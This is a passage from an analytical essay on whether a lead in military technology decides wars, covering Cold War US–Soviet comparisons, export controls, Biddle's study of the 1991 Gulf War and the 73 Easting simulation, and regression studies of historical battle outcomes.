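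| Statement to Congress | Basic technology | Weapons in service |
|---|---|---|
| Perry, for fiscal 1981 | US ahead in most critical areas, and by five years or more in computers and microelectronics | US advantage eroding, especially in ground forces |
| Department of Defense, for fiscal 1986 | US ahead in most of the twenty areas, with some leads eroding | Roughly equal in strategic and land forces, US ahead in air, naval and command systems, with shifts in the Soviets' favour |

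Perry attributed this to the age of the equipment. Most American ground equipment dated from the 1960s, and most Soviet ground equipment from the 1970s. If the typical dates were 1965 and 1975, and Soviet technology trailed by five to ten years, a Soviet tank of 1975 would contain technology that American industry could have built between 1965 and 1970. It would be level with the American tank it faced or up to five years ahead of it, even though American laboratories had never lost their lead.

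The difference in age came mostly from spending. Perry estimated that over the 1970s the Soviet Union invested $240 billion more than the United States in weapons, military research and construction. By 1979 its annual investment was 85% higher. Development took 8 to 15 years in the Soviet Union and about as long in the United States, but the Soviet system kept some 50 design bureaus fully employed and constantly improved existing models. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says* (1988) that the Soviets turned technology into weapons much faster because their procurement had fewer layers of management and less instability.

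According to Perry, the American lead in basic technology survived this spending because of the momentum of the 1960s, the Soviet system's weakness at radical innovation, and American commercial industry. The microprocessor, which guided the new precision weapons, was basically a commercial product.

These comparisons deserve some suspicion. Estimates of Soviet spending priced Soviet forces at what they would cost in the United States, which inflates the cost of anything that was cheap in the Soviet Union. Perry acknowledged the problem, reporting that total Soviet defence activity in 1979 was 50% larger than the American effort in dollars but only 30% larger in roubles. The department also had a reason to stress the erosion of the American lead, since Perry was asking for $57 billion. The Commanders Digest (1977), a Pentagon periodical, had already warned that the Soviets could reach clear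 military superiority in the 1980s. Brown called the annual discovery of a new Soviet challenge "such an old story".

The estimates of deployed equipment are more than propaganda, though, because they fit the known ages of the weapons and people outside the Pentagon reached a similar judgment. The department also attached a warning to its table, which compared only technology and left out numbers, tactics and training, and so does not show who would have won a battle.

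### What the Soviet Union acquired

In 1987 a National Academies panel reviewed export controls, drawing on classified briefings and visits to eleven countries. Its report, *Balancing the National Interest*, put the Soviet Union 5 to 10 years behind the West in most dual-use technology. The panel saw no sign that the gap was closing and thought it might be widening, because the Soviets depended on Western equipment that was already out of date. The West led in the most advanced weapons, but some Soviet equipment in the field was as modern as its Western counterpart. Citing a presidential commission on defence procurement, the panel added that this might reflect American delays in buying weapons rather than a failure of export controls.

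Western technology reached the Warsaw Pact by three main routes. Spies stole secrets and equipment, smugglers and middlemen diverted dual-use goods to forbidden buyers, and companies sold some goods legally. The best evidence came from the "Farewell" papers, Soviet documents that French intelligence obtained in 1981. They showed that the Soviet collection programme had met more than 3,500 requirements from 12 industrial ministries between 1976 and 1980. The Soviets estimated that about 70% of the items they targeted and eventually acquired were subject to some Western control. Western control lists evidently covered most of what Soviet planners wanted, but the controls had not stopped the Soviets from getting those items.

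The Congressional Research Service (1982) listed complete industrial processes for microelectronics, air-defence radars and components for laser weapons among the technologies that the Soviets had obtained. It is much less certain how much these acquisitions improved Soviet forces. According to the 1987 panel, intelligence agencies could rarely say without reservation that Western technology had contributed substantially to a Soviet weapon. The exceptions were isolated cases, such as when they found a Western component or a copy of one inside the weapon.

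The panel concluded that controls made Soviet acquisition slower and more expensive, and that most of the benefit came from controlling a narrow range of goods, such as very fast computers and equipment for making dense chips. According to an estimate in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, Western technology helped the Soviets through both of the links from technology to military performance. It cut the cost of Soviet programmes and freed research resources for other work, and it shortened development, so that better weapons arrived sooner.

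According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, Pentagon studies estimated that the Soviet military would save $500 million to $1 billion a year if it could get the technology that export controls denied it. Perry's figures imply that the Soviet Union was spending about $100 billion a year on weapons and military research around 1980, so the saving would be 1% at most, too little to change the balance of forces. The same studies estimated that matching the Soviet gains would cost the United States $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion a year. That is almost 15 times the Soviet saving, which only makes sense if the technology would have improved Soviet weapons far more than the saved money could, and the Pentagon's case had little evidence for that.

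The panel feared that export controls aimed at the Soviet bloc were also hampering trade among the allies, which funded the research that kept the West ahead. In 1985 CoCom countries took more than 60% of American exports, while the Soviet bloc took less than 1%. The panel favoured stronger common controls on trade with the Soviet bloc and fewer restrictions on trade among the allies.

### What each generation of weapons added

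A lead of five to ten years matters less if weapons hardly improve in that time. In a 1988 discussion in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Red vs. Blue*, a panellist warned against spending limited resources on staying ahead in areas that were already saturated. In *Slowing Military Change*, Alach (2008), a New Zealand Army analyst, tested a version of that idea by comparing successive generations of fighters, tanks and cruisers, and found that new weapons took longer to arrive and improved less on the ones they replaced.

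The pattern is clearest in the top speeds of American fighters:

| Fighter | Entered service | Top speed (km/h) | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-40 | 1940 | 609 | |
| F-84 | 1947 | 1,119 | +84% |
| F-104 | 1956 | 2,125 | +90% |
| F-4 | 1961 | 2,415 | +14% |
| F-15 | 1975 | 3,019 | +25% |
| F-16 | 1979 | 2,415 | −20% |
| F/A-18 | 1982 | 2,190 | −9% |

The F-104 took four years to go from design to service, and the F-15 took ten. The later F-22 took 24 years from its first requirements to service.

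Soviet tanks show a similar slowdown. The T-62 of 1961 replaced the T-54's rifled 100 mm gun with a more powerful smoothbore, and the T-64 added composite armour five years later. Alach regards every later Soviet and Russian tank as a descendant of the T-64. The interval between prototypes grew from five years in the 1960s to twelve between the T-80 and the T-90. American cruisers gained guided missiles in 1958 and nuclear power in 1961, but Alach sees no further leap until 1983, when the Aegis system greatly improved their ability to handle air and surface threats.

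Alach's conclusion depends on the choice of measure. The F-15's range was 77% greater than that of its predecessor, the F-4, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that it improved only slightly. It was also the first fighter that could reliably find and shoot at aircraft flying below it, despite ground clutter. The F-16 was slower than the F-15 because the air force wanted a cheap aircraft. Top speed approached a limit, but a fighter that sees its opponent first can win without being faster. The F-22's results in exercises, which Alach treats with caution, suggested that it was ten times as capable as its contemporaries.

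Alach makes an exception for electronics. By his figures, the central computer of an F-15 had 64 kilobytes of memory in 1975, and the F-22 had roughly 5,000 times as much in 2005. Memory therefore doubled about every 2.4 years, even though military computers lagged well behind commercial ones. At this pace, a five-year lead gives four times the memory, and a ten-year lead gives 17 times. The driving range of Soviet tanks, by contrast, rose from 450 km in the T-54 to about 600 km in the T-90 over 44 years. At that pace, a ten-year lead adds 7% to the range.

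These rates help explain where the American lead was useful. In its statement for fiscal 1986, the Pentagon named five areas of important advantage: computers and software, sensors, signal processing, telecommunications and automated production. Nearly all of them depended on electronics, where a lead of a given number of years produced the largest performance gap. However, more memory does not translate directly into more hits, and American forces had no large test of the equipment designed in this period until the Gulf War of 1991.

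### Slowing down to stay ahead

If rivals copy whatever a leader invents, the leader's research spending may also improve their weapons. In 2011, Leo Blanken and Jason Lepore modelled when a leader does better to slow its own innovation.

Suppose that the leader's strength is 12 and its rival's is 6. With the ratio form of the contest success function and an exponent of 1, the leader wins with a probability of 0.67. A new weapon then adds 6 to the leader's strength, and after some years the rival copies part of the gain:

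| Share of the gain that the rival copies | Leader's strength | Rival's strength | Leader's probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Half | 18 | 9 | 0.67 |
| All | 18 | 12 | 0.60 |

If a rival copies more than a certain share of a new weapon, the leader ends up less secure than it was before it invented the weapon, even if the invention cost nothing. That share equals the rival's strength divided by the leader's. It is half for a leader twice as strong as its rival and a quarter for a leader four times as strong, so countries with larger leads are more vulnerable to leaks.

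Innovation can still benefit the leader if copying takes long enough. If full copying takes eight years, the leader has a probability of 0.75 during those years and 0.60 afterwards. It would take another ten years at 0.60 to cancel the early gain, and the leader may have a new innovation by then. Export controls lengthen the early period, so they can be useful even when they cannot stop copying altogether.

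The argument for slowing down also depends on the ratio form and on what the rival would do alone. Under Hirshleifer's difference form, a rival that copies everything only restores the old gap of 6, so the leader wastes its money but loses no security. If the rival adds 3 units through its own research whatever the leader does, the threshold rises from one half to three-quarters, because the lead shrinks if the leader does nothing.

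American military investment fell in real terms every year from 1970 until 1975, while Soviet investment kept growing at about 4% a year. The American cuts were not a deliberate pause in innovation, and much research continued. But there is no sign that the cuts persuaded Soviet planners to slow down, and during these years the Soviet Union built the ground equipment that worried Perry.

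## The Gulf War of 1991

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990. In January 1991, a coalition led by the United States went to war to expel the Iraqi army, whose best tanks were Soviet. The coalition won so quickly, and lost so few soldiers, that the war became the standard example of a technological lead producing a one-sided victory.

The Coalition had 795,000 troops, of whom 540,000 were American. Estimates of the Iraqi force facing them on the eve of the ground invasion range from 183,000 to 547,000. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study for the US Air Force, estimated 200,000 to 220,000. Iraq's 26 conscript infantry divisions held a fortified line near the Saudi border. Nine better-quality army divisions stood behind them, and the eight divisions of the elite Republican Guard were well to the rear.

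After more than five weeks of bombing, the ground invasion began on 24 February and lasted 100 hours. Two Marine divisions drove straight into Kuwait near the coast, while the main force swung around the western end of the Iraqi line and turned east towards the Guard. Most of the conscripts surrendered. Perhaps three of the Guard's divisions and three army divisions took up positions to cover the retreat of the rest. They fought, and Coalition tanks destroyed them in about two days.

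The war killed 240 Coalition soldiers, about one in 3,300. Malkasian (2021) gives a rate of one in 3,700, which fits the American contingent alone, and compares it with two to five in every hundred in most earlier wars. The United States suffered fewer than three casualties for every hundred it inflicted, a loss-exchange ratio below 0.03. This ratio is approximate because nobody has an exact count of Iraqi casualties.

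*Victory Misunderstood* (Stephen Biddle, 1996) reports that the best published forecast of Coalition casualties was three times too high, and that most were more than ten times too high. The Coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967, which some forecasters had used as their model of an easy victory.

### The technological explanation

The usual explanation for the result is the Coalition's technology. Stealth aircraft and weapons for suppressing air defences gave the Coalition control of the air. Precision-guided bombs then destroyed Iraqi vehicles and wore down morale for weeks before the two armies met. The American M1A1 tank had thermal sights, which detect heat and so work at night and through blowing sand. Its gun could destroy an enemy tank with the first shot at 3,000 metres. New navigation equipment helped the main force cross trackless desert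 to get around the Iraqi line.

Many defence analysts concluded that a "revolution in military affairs" had begun, in which precision strikes and the struggle for information would decide wars. Biddle, then a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which works for the Pentagon, thought they had misread the war. For each explanation, he asked what else would have to be true if it were right.

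Bombing alone did not settle the outcome, because about 2,000 Iraqi tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived it. Air attacks destroyed an average of 48% of Iraq's tanks, but under 24% of the Republican Guard's. Biddle counted at least 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles in units that fought back. By comparison, the entire German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. In 1967, an Arab force with 2,250 tanks destroyed about 300 Israeli tanks. At that rate, 1,200 Iraqi vehicles would have destroyed 160 Coalition vehicles, four times as many as the Coalition lost.

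Superior tanks do not seem to explain why American losses were low. The Marines fought mainly in M60A1 tanks from the 1960s, most of which lacked thermal sights, yet they lost a smaller share of their tanks than the Army did. At the Army's National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, units with M1A1s usually lose exercises to a resident opposing force that plays an enemy with Soviet T-72s.

Both comparisons have flaws. The Marine Corps estimated that most of the Iraqi armoured vehicles its forces destroyed were empty when hit, so its old tanks had an easier task than fighting crewed vehicles. The opposing force in the Mojave fights repeatedly on the same ground, which no real enemy of the United States would have done. Still, the two comparisons together make it hard to attribute the outcome to the tank alone.

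Other writers attributed the one-sided result to the Iraqis, arguing that they were too few, too demoralised or too incompetent to resist. Local numbers don't support the claim that they were too few. At Medina Ridge, a Republican Guard brigade in prepared positions faced an attacking force of about its own size, and lost its armour in 40 minutes without killing any Americans. The Iraqis were incompetent, but many incompetent armies before 1991 had inflicted far heavier losses in defeat. The British loss rate against the Italians in North Africa in 1941 was at least ten times the Coalition's in 1991, as was the Royal Marines' loss rate against Argentine conscripts in 1982.

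### How new weapons raised the price of mistakes

Biddle's own explanation is that skill and technology each increased the other's effect. Iraqi mistakes left openings for advanced weapons that a competent defender would have closed, and those weapons made ordinary mistakes disastrous.

The Republican Guard's positions are the simplest example. Western armies dig tanks into the ground and hide the excavated soil. The Guard piled sand around its vehicles on the surface, and on a flat plain the mounds made each position visible from thousands of metres away. The sand gave no protection either, and American crews watched their shells pass through it and the vehicle behind it and keep going. Attackers on foot with light machine guns could have exploited the same mistake much less.

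The American weapon's advantage on the proving ground is of little use against a tank dug in properly below ground level. A thermal sight cannot see the tank, and the 120 mm gun cannot shoot through enough earth to reach it.

Bombing also made Iraqi mistakes more harmful in a less obvious way. After weeks of air attack, crews had learned that their vehicles were the targets, so they left many of them empty and ran to shelters whenever something exploded. With timely warning from observation posts, they could have returned to their vehicles before a ground attack. At the Battle of 73 Easting, the Guard's forward posts sent no warning, and their commander did not treat their silence as a sign of attack. Many crews apparently thought the opening shots were another air raid. In one sector, the Americans observed no Iraqi return fire until about 18 minutes after first contact.

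The attackers also had to be skilled enough to use these openings. At 73 Easting, the American regiment kept a tight formation through a sandstorm and hit with 182 of its 215 shots, a higher hit rate than crews achieved on peacetime ranges.

### Force employment and the modern system

In his 2004 book *Military Power*, Biddle described a particular form of force employment (how a force uses its equipment), the "modern system", which armies developed during the First World War to survive artillery and machine guns. Its main tactical elements are:

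- cover and concealment, which means using the ground to stay unseen and protected;
- dispersion, which means spreading out so that one shell hits few soldiers;
- suppression, which means firing at defenders so that they keep their heads down while others move;
- small-unit manoeuvre, in which squads choose their own routes instead of advancing in lines;
- combined arms, in which tanks, infantry and artillery work together and cover one another's weaknesses.

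Almost every Iraqi failure in 1991 was a failure in a technique such as concealment, suppression or combined arms. The mounds of sand gave away Iraqi positions. When the Republican Guard counterattacked at 73 Easting, it used almost no artillery against the American guns and laid no smoke to hide its advance, so it lacked both suppression and combined arms.

The modern system reduces the effect of new weapons because most of them have to find a target before their range or accuracy matters. It is also hard to learn, because small units need leaders who can act without orders and different branches need long practice together. Biddle wrote in 1996 that researchers poorly understood the causes of such skill and that nobody had studied it systematically across countries.

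### The Battle of 73 Easting, refought on a computer

In the Battle of 73 Easting, on the afternoon of 26 February, three troops of the 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment, a scouting force with 68 armoured vehicles, ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard's Tawakalna division. The lead troop, under Captain H. R. McMaster, attacked at once with nine tanks and twelve Bradleys (lightly armoured vehicles that carry scouts and anti-tank missiles), and hit 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle the Iraqis had lost 113. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American, and friendly fire destroyed a second American vehicle.

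IDA, the Army and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA then reconstructed the battle minute by minute from surveys of the site and interviews with the participants. Analysts put the data into Janus, an Army simulation that tracks individual weapons and determines the result of each shot partly by chance. The base case reproduced the historical movements and technology, including the two Iraqi mistakes of poor positions and missing warning. The Americans lost two vehicles on average in this case, close to the real figure.

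The analysts then changed one or more features at a time and ran the battle again:

| Run | Iraqi mistakes | American technology | American formation | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Poor positions, no warning | Full | Concentrated | 2 |
| A | None | Full | Concentrated | Almost 50 |
| B | No warning | Full | Concentrated | 5 |
| C | Poor positions | Full | Concentrated | About 2 |
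| D | Poor positions | No thermal sights | Concentrated | 39 |
| E | Poor positions, no warning | No thermal sights | Concentrated | 16 |
| F | Poor positions, no warning | No thermal sights, no air supremacy | Concentrated | 40 |
| G | Poor positions, no warning | Full | Strung out | More than 25 |

Correcting the positions alone raised American losses by three vehicles, and correcting the warning alone had almost no effect on them. Correcting both raised American losses to almost 50, compared with about 5 if the two effects had simply added up, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. The ratio of American to Iraqi vehicle losses rose from 0.02 to about 1.7, with no change in either side's technology.

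In run A, the Iraqi tanks waited out of sight in deep holes and drove up a ramp to fire only when their own crews saw a target. The Americans could see through the sandstorm, but the tanks stayed hidden until the Americans came within range of ordinary Iraqi sights. Leaving the tanks exposed or letting the crews be surprised was enough to lose this protection. The Americans could hit an exposed tank from long range even if its crew was alert, and a surprised crew was an easy target even in a good position.

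Run G shows that the attacking side needed skill. The Americans arrived in small groups, and the Iraqis who survived each encounter were ready for the next one. The same effect appears in MacKay's battles, where an army that sends its two halves into the fight one after the other loses a battle it would otherwise win.

Lanchester's square law gives a rough estimate of the American force's quality from these results. If the simulated Iraqis had 86 vehicles and lost them all in the base case, an American vehicle was worth about 28 Iraqi ones in quality. In run A, the same calculation gives a value of about 1. The same machines fought the same opponents in both runs, so almost the whole performance gap in this battle depended on how the Iraqis used the ground and their radios.

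The runs complicate one of Biddle's conclusions, however. He argued that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies. Thermal sights saved the Americans 14 vehicles when the Iraqis made both mistakes (runs E and the base case), but 37 when the Iraqis sent a warning and still had poor positions (runs D and C). Against a defence without either mistake, the sights could have saved at most 18, because only 18 of the 68 vehicles survived with them. The sights therefore helped most against a defender of middling competence, since other advantages were already enough against the worst defenders.

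### What the simulation left out

Janus gives every simulated crew American-level performance unless the analysts build in a mistake. The Iraqi crews in the base case therefore shot more accurately and kept their vehicles running better than the real crews did. Run A represents an army with Iraqi equipment and nearly American skill, which is far more capable than the real Guard would have been with better-dug positions and a working radio. Biddle said this plainly, but it is easy to miss from the loss counts alone.

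The jump to almost 50 American losses also requires positions in which the Iraqi tanks can hide completely. In the Army's own runs, the improved positions hid each tank's hull but left its turret exposed, and American losses stayed much closer to those in runs B and C.

The analysts also kept the historical movements in every run. One officer from the regiment said that he would have used the same plan in any of these situations, but he meant the plan made before the battle. A real commander who had lost ten vehicles in a few minutes might well have stopped and waited for the heavier divisions behind him. The figure of almost 50 is therefore best read as the losses from continuing the historical attack. No run gave the Iraqis better equipment, so the experiment tested the effect of American technology but not how better Iraqi equipment would have changed the result by narrowing the American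 lead.

### Three replies and an answer

In 1997 the journal *International Security*, which had published Biddle's article, printed three replies. Biddle answered them there and, at greater length, in an IDA paper. According to *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle 1997), the political scientist Daryl Press argued that the Coalition had advantages in both skill and technology, and that either would have been enough. Press cited the Burqan oil field, where Marines with older equipment defeated an Iraqi counterattack without loss, as evidence that skill was sufficient. He argued that technology was also sufficient because Iraqi tanks at Wadi al-Batin scored hits at close range but failed to penetrate the armour of the M1A1.

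Biddle replied that Burqan was a poor test, because defenders have often beaten clumsy attacks with few losses, while the typical Gulf battle was a Coalition assault on prepared positions. His answer on Wadi al-Batin is stronger. At least 76 Iraqi T-72s fired from stationary positions at point-blank range and scored only between 4 and 11 hits, but they still destroyed four M1A1s by hitting them in the thinner side or rear armour. In the Second World War, about 70% of German gun hits on American Sherman tanks struck those parts, so a skilled defender could expect many such shots.

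Press and Biddle disagree partly because they ask different questions. Press wanted to explain a lopsided victory, while Biddle wanted to explain why the coalition's loss rate was a tenth of Israel's in 1967. A government that only wants to know whether it would win may find Press's question more useful, and the 1967 war suggests that a large difference in skill can be enough to win.

In his reply to Press, Biddle suspected that the result would have been much the same if the Iraqis had owned American equipment and used it as badly as they used their own. By this account, the Coalition needed sufficiently lethal weapons and a skill advantage, but it did not need better technology than Iraq. Biddle did not test this. Iraqi crews with thermal sights would have seen the Americans coming through the sandstorm, which might have greatly increased the attackers' losses, though the sights would not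 have helped crews who were in air-raid shelters.

Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts instead attributed the outcome to "situation awareness", or how well each side knew what was happening around it, and to friction, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's word for the mishaps that make simple things difficult in war. They also accused Biddle of relying on one simulated battle and leaving out air power. According to Biddle, they held that bombing had already blinded and pinned down the Iraqi army and made the surviving units irrelevant.

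The charge about the simulation is unfair, since the simulation fills about eight of the article's forty pages and most of the argument against rival explanations does not use it. On air power, Biddle pointed out that the "pinned down" Iraqis had moved some 600 tanks into the path of the main American force. Bombing cannot explain their lack of skill either, because they had performed hardly better in their long war with Iran, where they faced no serious air threat. In the two battles that Mahnken and Watts chose as illustrations, Khafji and Burqan, the Iraqis surprised the Coalition at the start, but the Coalition still won. But good sensors and good training together produce awareness of the battlefield, so it fits into Biddle's explanation more easily than either side allowed. Watts's *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* also uses the Gulf War to argue that friction persists despite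 new technology.

Thomas Keaney also gave air power the leading role. He objected that 73 Easting was one of the few places where the Iraqis had massed on a front of any size. The battle involved about 100 of the roughly 1,200 armoured vehicles that blocked the American advance, but Biddle showed that the other battles against this force ended in much the same way. Keaney also argued that later American units would have overrun the Iraqis even if the first had failed. Biddle answered that his subject was casualties, and that losing 70% of every leading unit would have been terrible whoever won. Biddle's answer assumes that commanders would have repeated an attack in which they had just lost most of a unit, which is hard to believe after the first day.

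The critics also disagreed about air power. Press's later article, *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War* (2001), went further than Biddle had. It called air power "neither sufficient nor necessary" for the victory and credited the training and equipment of American and British ground troops.

### Training as the main explanation

The military historian Trevor Dupuy (1997), in *Technology and the Human Factor in War*, accepted that technology had been important in 1991, but argued that the coalition won by such a wide margin mainly because its troops were better trained, more skilled and more dedicated. His evidence came largely from earlier wars. In 1973 Israeli and Arab tanks were about equally good, and Soviet-made air defences cancelled much of Israel's advantage in the air, yet the Israelis fought far more effectively. He saw no British technological advantage in the Falklands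 War of 1982, and attributed the one-sided ground battles to skill and determination.

To measure quality, Dupuy estimated the ratio of the two sides' power from their numbers, weapons and positions, then compared it with the ratio implied by the outcome. At Antietam in the American Civil War, he estimated that the Confederates had 0.71 times the Union's power, but they performed as if they had 1.16 times, so their effectiveness was 1.16 / 0.71, or 1.63. He credited the difference to Robert E. Lee's generalship.

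This measure includes all of the estimate's errors. If Dupuy's model undervalued thermal sights, for example, their contribution in 1991 would appear as the quality of American soldiers. His Falklands case also supports Biddle's argument. The more skilled side won the ground war there without a technological advantage, but its loss rate was at least ten times that of 1991, so skill alone cannot explain the low losses in the Gulf.

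Biddle concluded, much as Dupuy did, that the United States should not pay for faster modernisation by cutting training. He doubted that an army could let its skills decay and then rebuild them quickly when a threat appeared. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) extends the argument to armies with AI and autonomous weapons, predicting that human skill will matter more in them.

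### How much one war can show

The Coalition had an advantage over Iraq in nearly everything that could matter. It had better weapons and better soldiers, more troops in the theatre, command of the air, and more than five months to bring in supplies and choose when to attack. These advantages were present together in most of the battles.

The Marines did well with old tanks, so the newest tank was not necessary on every front, and at Medina Ridge the attackers did not need superior numbers at the point of contact. But no Iraqi unit defended itself with anything like Western skill, so the war contains no example of advanced weapons used against a competent defence, the case Biddle's argument depends on. For that case he had to rely on the simulation and on exercises in the Mojave.

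The war also cannot show how much a lead of a given size is worth. An extra five years of American technology might have changed almost nothing, since losses were already close to zero, and the Marines' results suggest that a lead several years shorter might also have been enough in places. Against a better army, the same five years could have mattered a great deal. Planners who rely on 1991 can therefore send too small a force against a skilled enemy or a needlessly large one against an army like Iraq's. Estimating the value of a lead would require evidence from many battles in which skill and technology vary separately.

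## Statistical tests on historical battles

Researchers run regressions on large sets of battles to separate the effects of technology, numbers and skill. A regression estimates how much an outcome changes with one factor when the other measured factors stay the same.

In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle tested whether material strength predicts the outcomes of battles. As the Dupuy Institute explains, he distinguished systemic theories of technology from dyadic ones. Systemic theories concern whether a period's weapons favour attack or defence. Dyadic theories, which include claims about a technological lead, concern the gap between two particular opponents.

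*Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (Beckley 2010) reports that several material indicators failed to predict the casualty ratios in Biddle's battles. The results for ground gained were mixed, because the density of the defending troops did affect how far attackers advanced. Biddle wrote that the standard measures of military capability were "no better than coin flips" at predicting outcomes. Much of the later dispute is about whether material advantages matter less than people think or the usual indicators measure the wrong thing.

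### Casualties in 381 battles

In *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, Biddle and Stephen Long studied whether democracies fight better than other states. They used a list of battles that the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, a private body, had compiled for the US Army. After cleaning, the list held 381 battles from the Russo-Japanese War to Israel's war in Lebanon in 1982, but only 223 had complete data.

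Biddle and Long used the logarithm of the attacker's loss-exchange ratio as their outcome variable, so that ratios of 2 and 0.5 count as equally far from an even exchange. They looked for associations with troop numbers, weapons, schooling, democracy, recent coups and culture, using each country's main religion as a rough indicator of culture.

The study measured technology as the number of tanks, artillery pieces and ground-attack sorties per soldier, adding both sides together. This measure shows how mechanised a battle was, but not which side had the better machines. A hundred modern tanks facing a hundred obsolete ones count the same as two hundred identical tanks. There was little alternative, because the battle list records how many weapons of each type an army had but not their models or performance. The study therefore tests a systemic theory of technology and cannot detect a performance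 gap between the two sides.

Even as a systemic test, Biddle and Long's regression showed no effect of tanks or aircraft that could be distinguished from chance. Artillery had a detectable effect in one version, where five more guns per thousand soldiers were associated with attacker losses about 5% higher relative to the defender's.

Democracy was associated with better exchange ratios for attackers when the regression included only democracy, troops and weapons, but with worse ratios once it also included schooling, coups and culture. An estimate for technology could be just as sensitive to which variables are included, because technologically advanced countries also tend to be rich, well schooled and politically stable.

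### Adding income per head

Beckley took the same battles and added one variable, the attacker's share of the two sides' combined income per head. He thought the earlier tests were unfair to material explanations because a loss-exchange ratio measures the quality of each side's soldiers, whereas total troops, budgets and GDP measure quantity. A fair test therefore has to divide a country's resources by its population. Russia, for example, had plenty of men and little capital in both world wars, so it sent many soldiers into battle without rifles. It could win that way, but we should not expect it to have had good loss-exchange ratios.

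The table shows the change in the attacker's loss-exchange ratio compared with a battle between equals. The percentages are calculated from the published coefficients, on the assumption that the logarithms are natural. A minus sign means fewer attacker losses per enemy casualty, and "uncertain" marks estimates that could easily be zero.

| Attacker's situation | Biddle and Long | With income per head added, Beckley |
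|---|---|---|
| Twice the defender's income per head | Not included | −27% |
| Twice the defender's schooling per person | −17% | −4%, uncertain |
| Defender had more coups in the previous five years | −14%, uncertain | −27% |
| Israel attacking an Arab opponent | −54% | −16%, uncertain |
| United States attacking Japan or North Korea | −69% | −31%, uncertain |
| Twice the defender's troops | +9%, uncertain | +4%, uncertain |
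| Attacker democratic, defender not at all | +20% | +43% |

Schooling and culture lose most of their apparent effect on military performance once the regression controls for income per head. Beckley concluded that rich countries fight better because they are rich, and that researchers had mistaken some side effects of wealth for causes. For example, Israel's apparent cultural advantage over Arab armies shrinks by more than two-thirds when the regression accounts for Israel's higher income.

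The income effect is solid but moderate. An attacker twice as rich as the defender has an exchange ratio 12% to 40% lower, allowing for the margin of error. If we assume, generously, that income per head reflects only technology and grows by 2% a year, a country twice as rich is 35 years ahead. A country five years ahead is 10% richer, and its exchange ratio is about 5% better. That improvement is far too small to explain the Gulf War, although a five-year lead creates a much larger gap in military electronics than in income.

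### How firm the income result is

Beckley checked his basic finding in several ways. He dropped the battles in which the two sides' incomes differed most, and he kept only one battle per month for each pair of opponents. He replaced income with energy use and with iron and steel production per head. He also tested a separate set of wars between two countries, fought from 1898 to 1987. In all these checks, the more developed side did better on average.

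The claim that wealth makes culture irrelevant has weaker support. When Beckley replaced income with energy use or steel production in the full regression, neither had a significant effect, and the culture variables became significant again. He reports this in a footnote, though it affects one of the article's main conclusions. Either income per head captures something that steel and energy miss, or the battle data are too limited to separate the effect of wealth from those of other traits of wealthy countries.

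In another footnote, Beckley reports a variance inflation factor of 8.98 for relative income, a little below the value of 10 at which many researchers start to worry. This means the other variables in the regression already predict about 89% of the variation in relative income, so the estimate of its effect depends on the remaining 11%. The estimated penalty for democracy also doubled when Beckley added income to the regression. Because rich countries are often democracies, part of that penalty may only offset an overestimated income effect.

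### Why income per head is not technology

Beckley argues that development improves both equipment and skill, so he does not treat income per head as a measure of weapons alone. On equipment, he cites Fascist Italy, which in the mid-1930s spent more on defence than Britain, France or the United States. Its industry was so weak that it entered the Second World War with biplanes half as fast as Allied aircraft and 3.5-ton tanks that carried two machine guns. Development brought a broader advantage in the war against Japan, where American troops stayed healthy while disease ravaged Japanese units.

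He argues that skill depends on practice, and that poor countries cannot spare the ammunition, fuel and engine hours that good training requires. Soviet T-62 tank engines reportedly wore out within 500 hours, so the army stored most of its tanks and took them out for special exercises once or twice a year. A richer army with the same tank design would have had more capable crews.

Beckley's challenge to Biddle is therefore less direct than it first appears. He shows that material conditions do predict battlefield performance when the measure reflects quality. But Biddle could accept this and still hold that skill decides battles, because rich countries may win exchanges mainly by training soldiers to hide, disperse and support one another. The dataset has no measure of force employment, so the regression cannot separate the contributions of better weapons and more skilled soldiers to the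 27%. The distinction matters to a government that expects its engineers to provide an advantage, because a new sensor does not provide decades of officer training.

Military spending per soldier looks like a closer measure of equipment than income. In a simple regression on 322 battles that included both, attackers that spent twice as much per soldier had an exchange ratio 11% better, and those with twice the income had one 12% better. When Beckley added the other variables, which cut the sample to 216 battles, the effect of spending disappeared and that of income remained. He concluded that a country cannot simply buy an effective army and has to develop one. If so, the resource link is weaker than it appears from budget comparisons, since extra money for arms would do little without the industry and training behind it.

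Biddle and Long, however, had already rejected spending per soldier as a measure of technology because conscripts are cheap, navies and air forces are expensive, and the United States pays heavily to move its forces overseas. The estimated effect of a measure this noisy could easily disappear when a regression includes more variables, even if better equipment mattered.

### Numbers and victory

Troop numbers hardly affected the exchange ratio in these regressions, but they did help determine which side won in a study of battles from 1600 to 1973, Ralph Rotte and Christoph Schmidt's *On the Production of Victory* (2002). Numerical superiority remained important throughout the period, contrary to the literature's emphasis on technology when the paper appeared. Leadership, morale and surprise also continued to matter as weapons changed.

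Under Lanchester's linear law, an army's size does not affect how many casualties it suffers for each one it inflicts, but the larger army can win because it still has soldiers left when the smaller one runs out. Under the square law, an army with twice as many units as its opponent, all of equal quality, would lose only 27 for every 100 it destroyed. The regressions show no sign of an advantage that large.

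Data from historical battles could appear to fit the linear law even if the battles do not follow it, because generals send more troops against positions that they expect to be strong. An attacker with a large numerical advantage therefore often faces a harder task, which could hide the benefit of the extra troops. The same problem affects technology whenever a commander gives the best-equipped units the hardest assignments.

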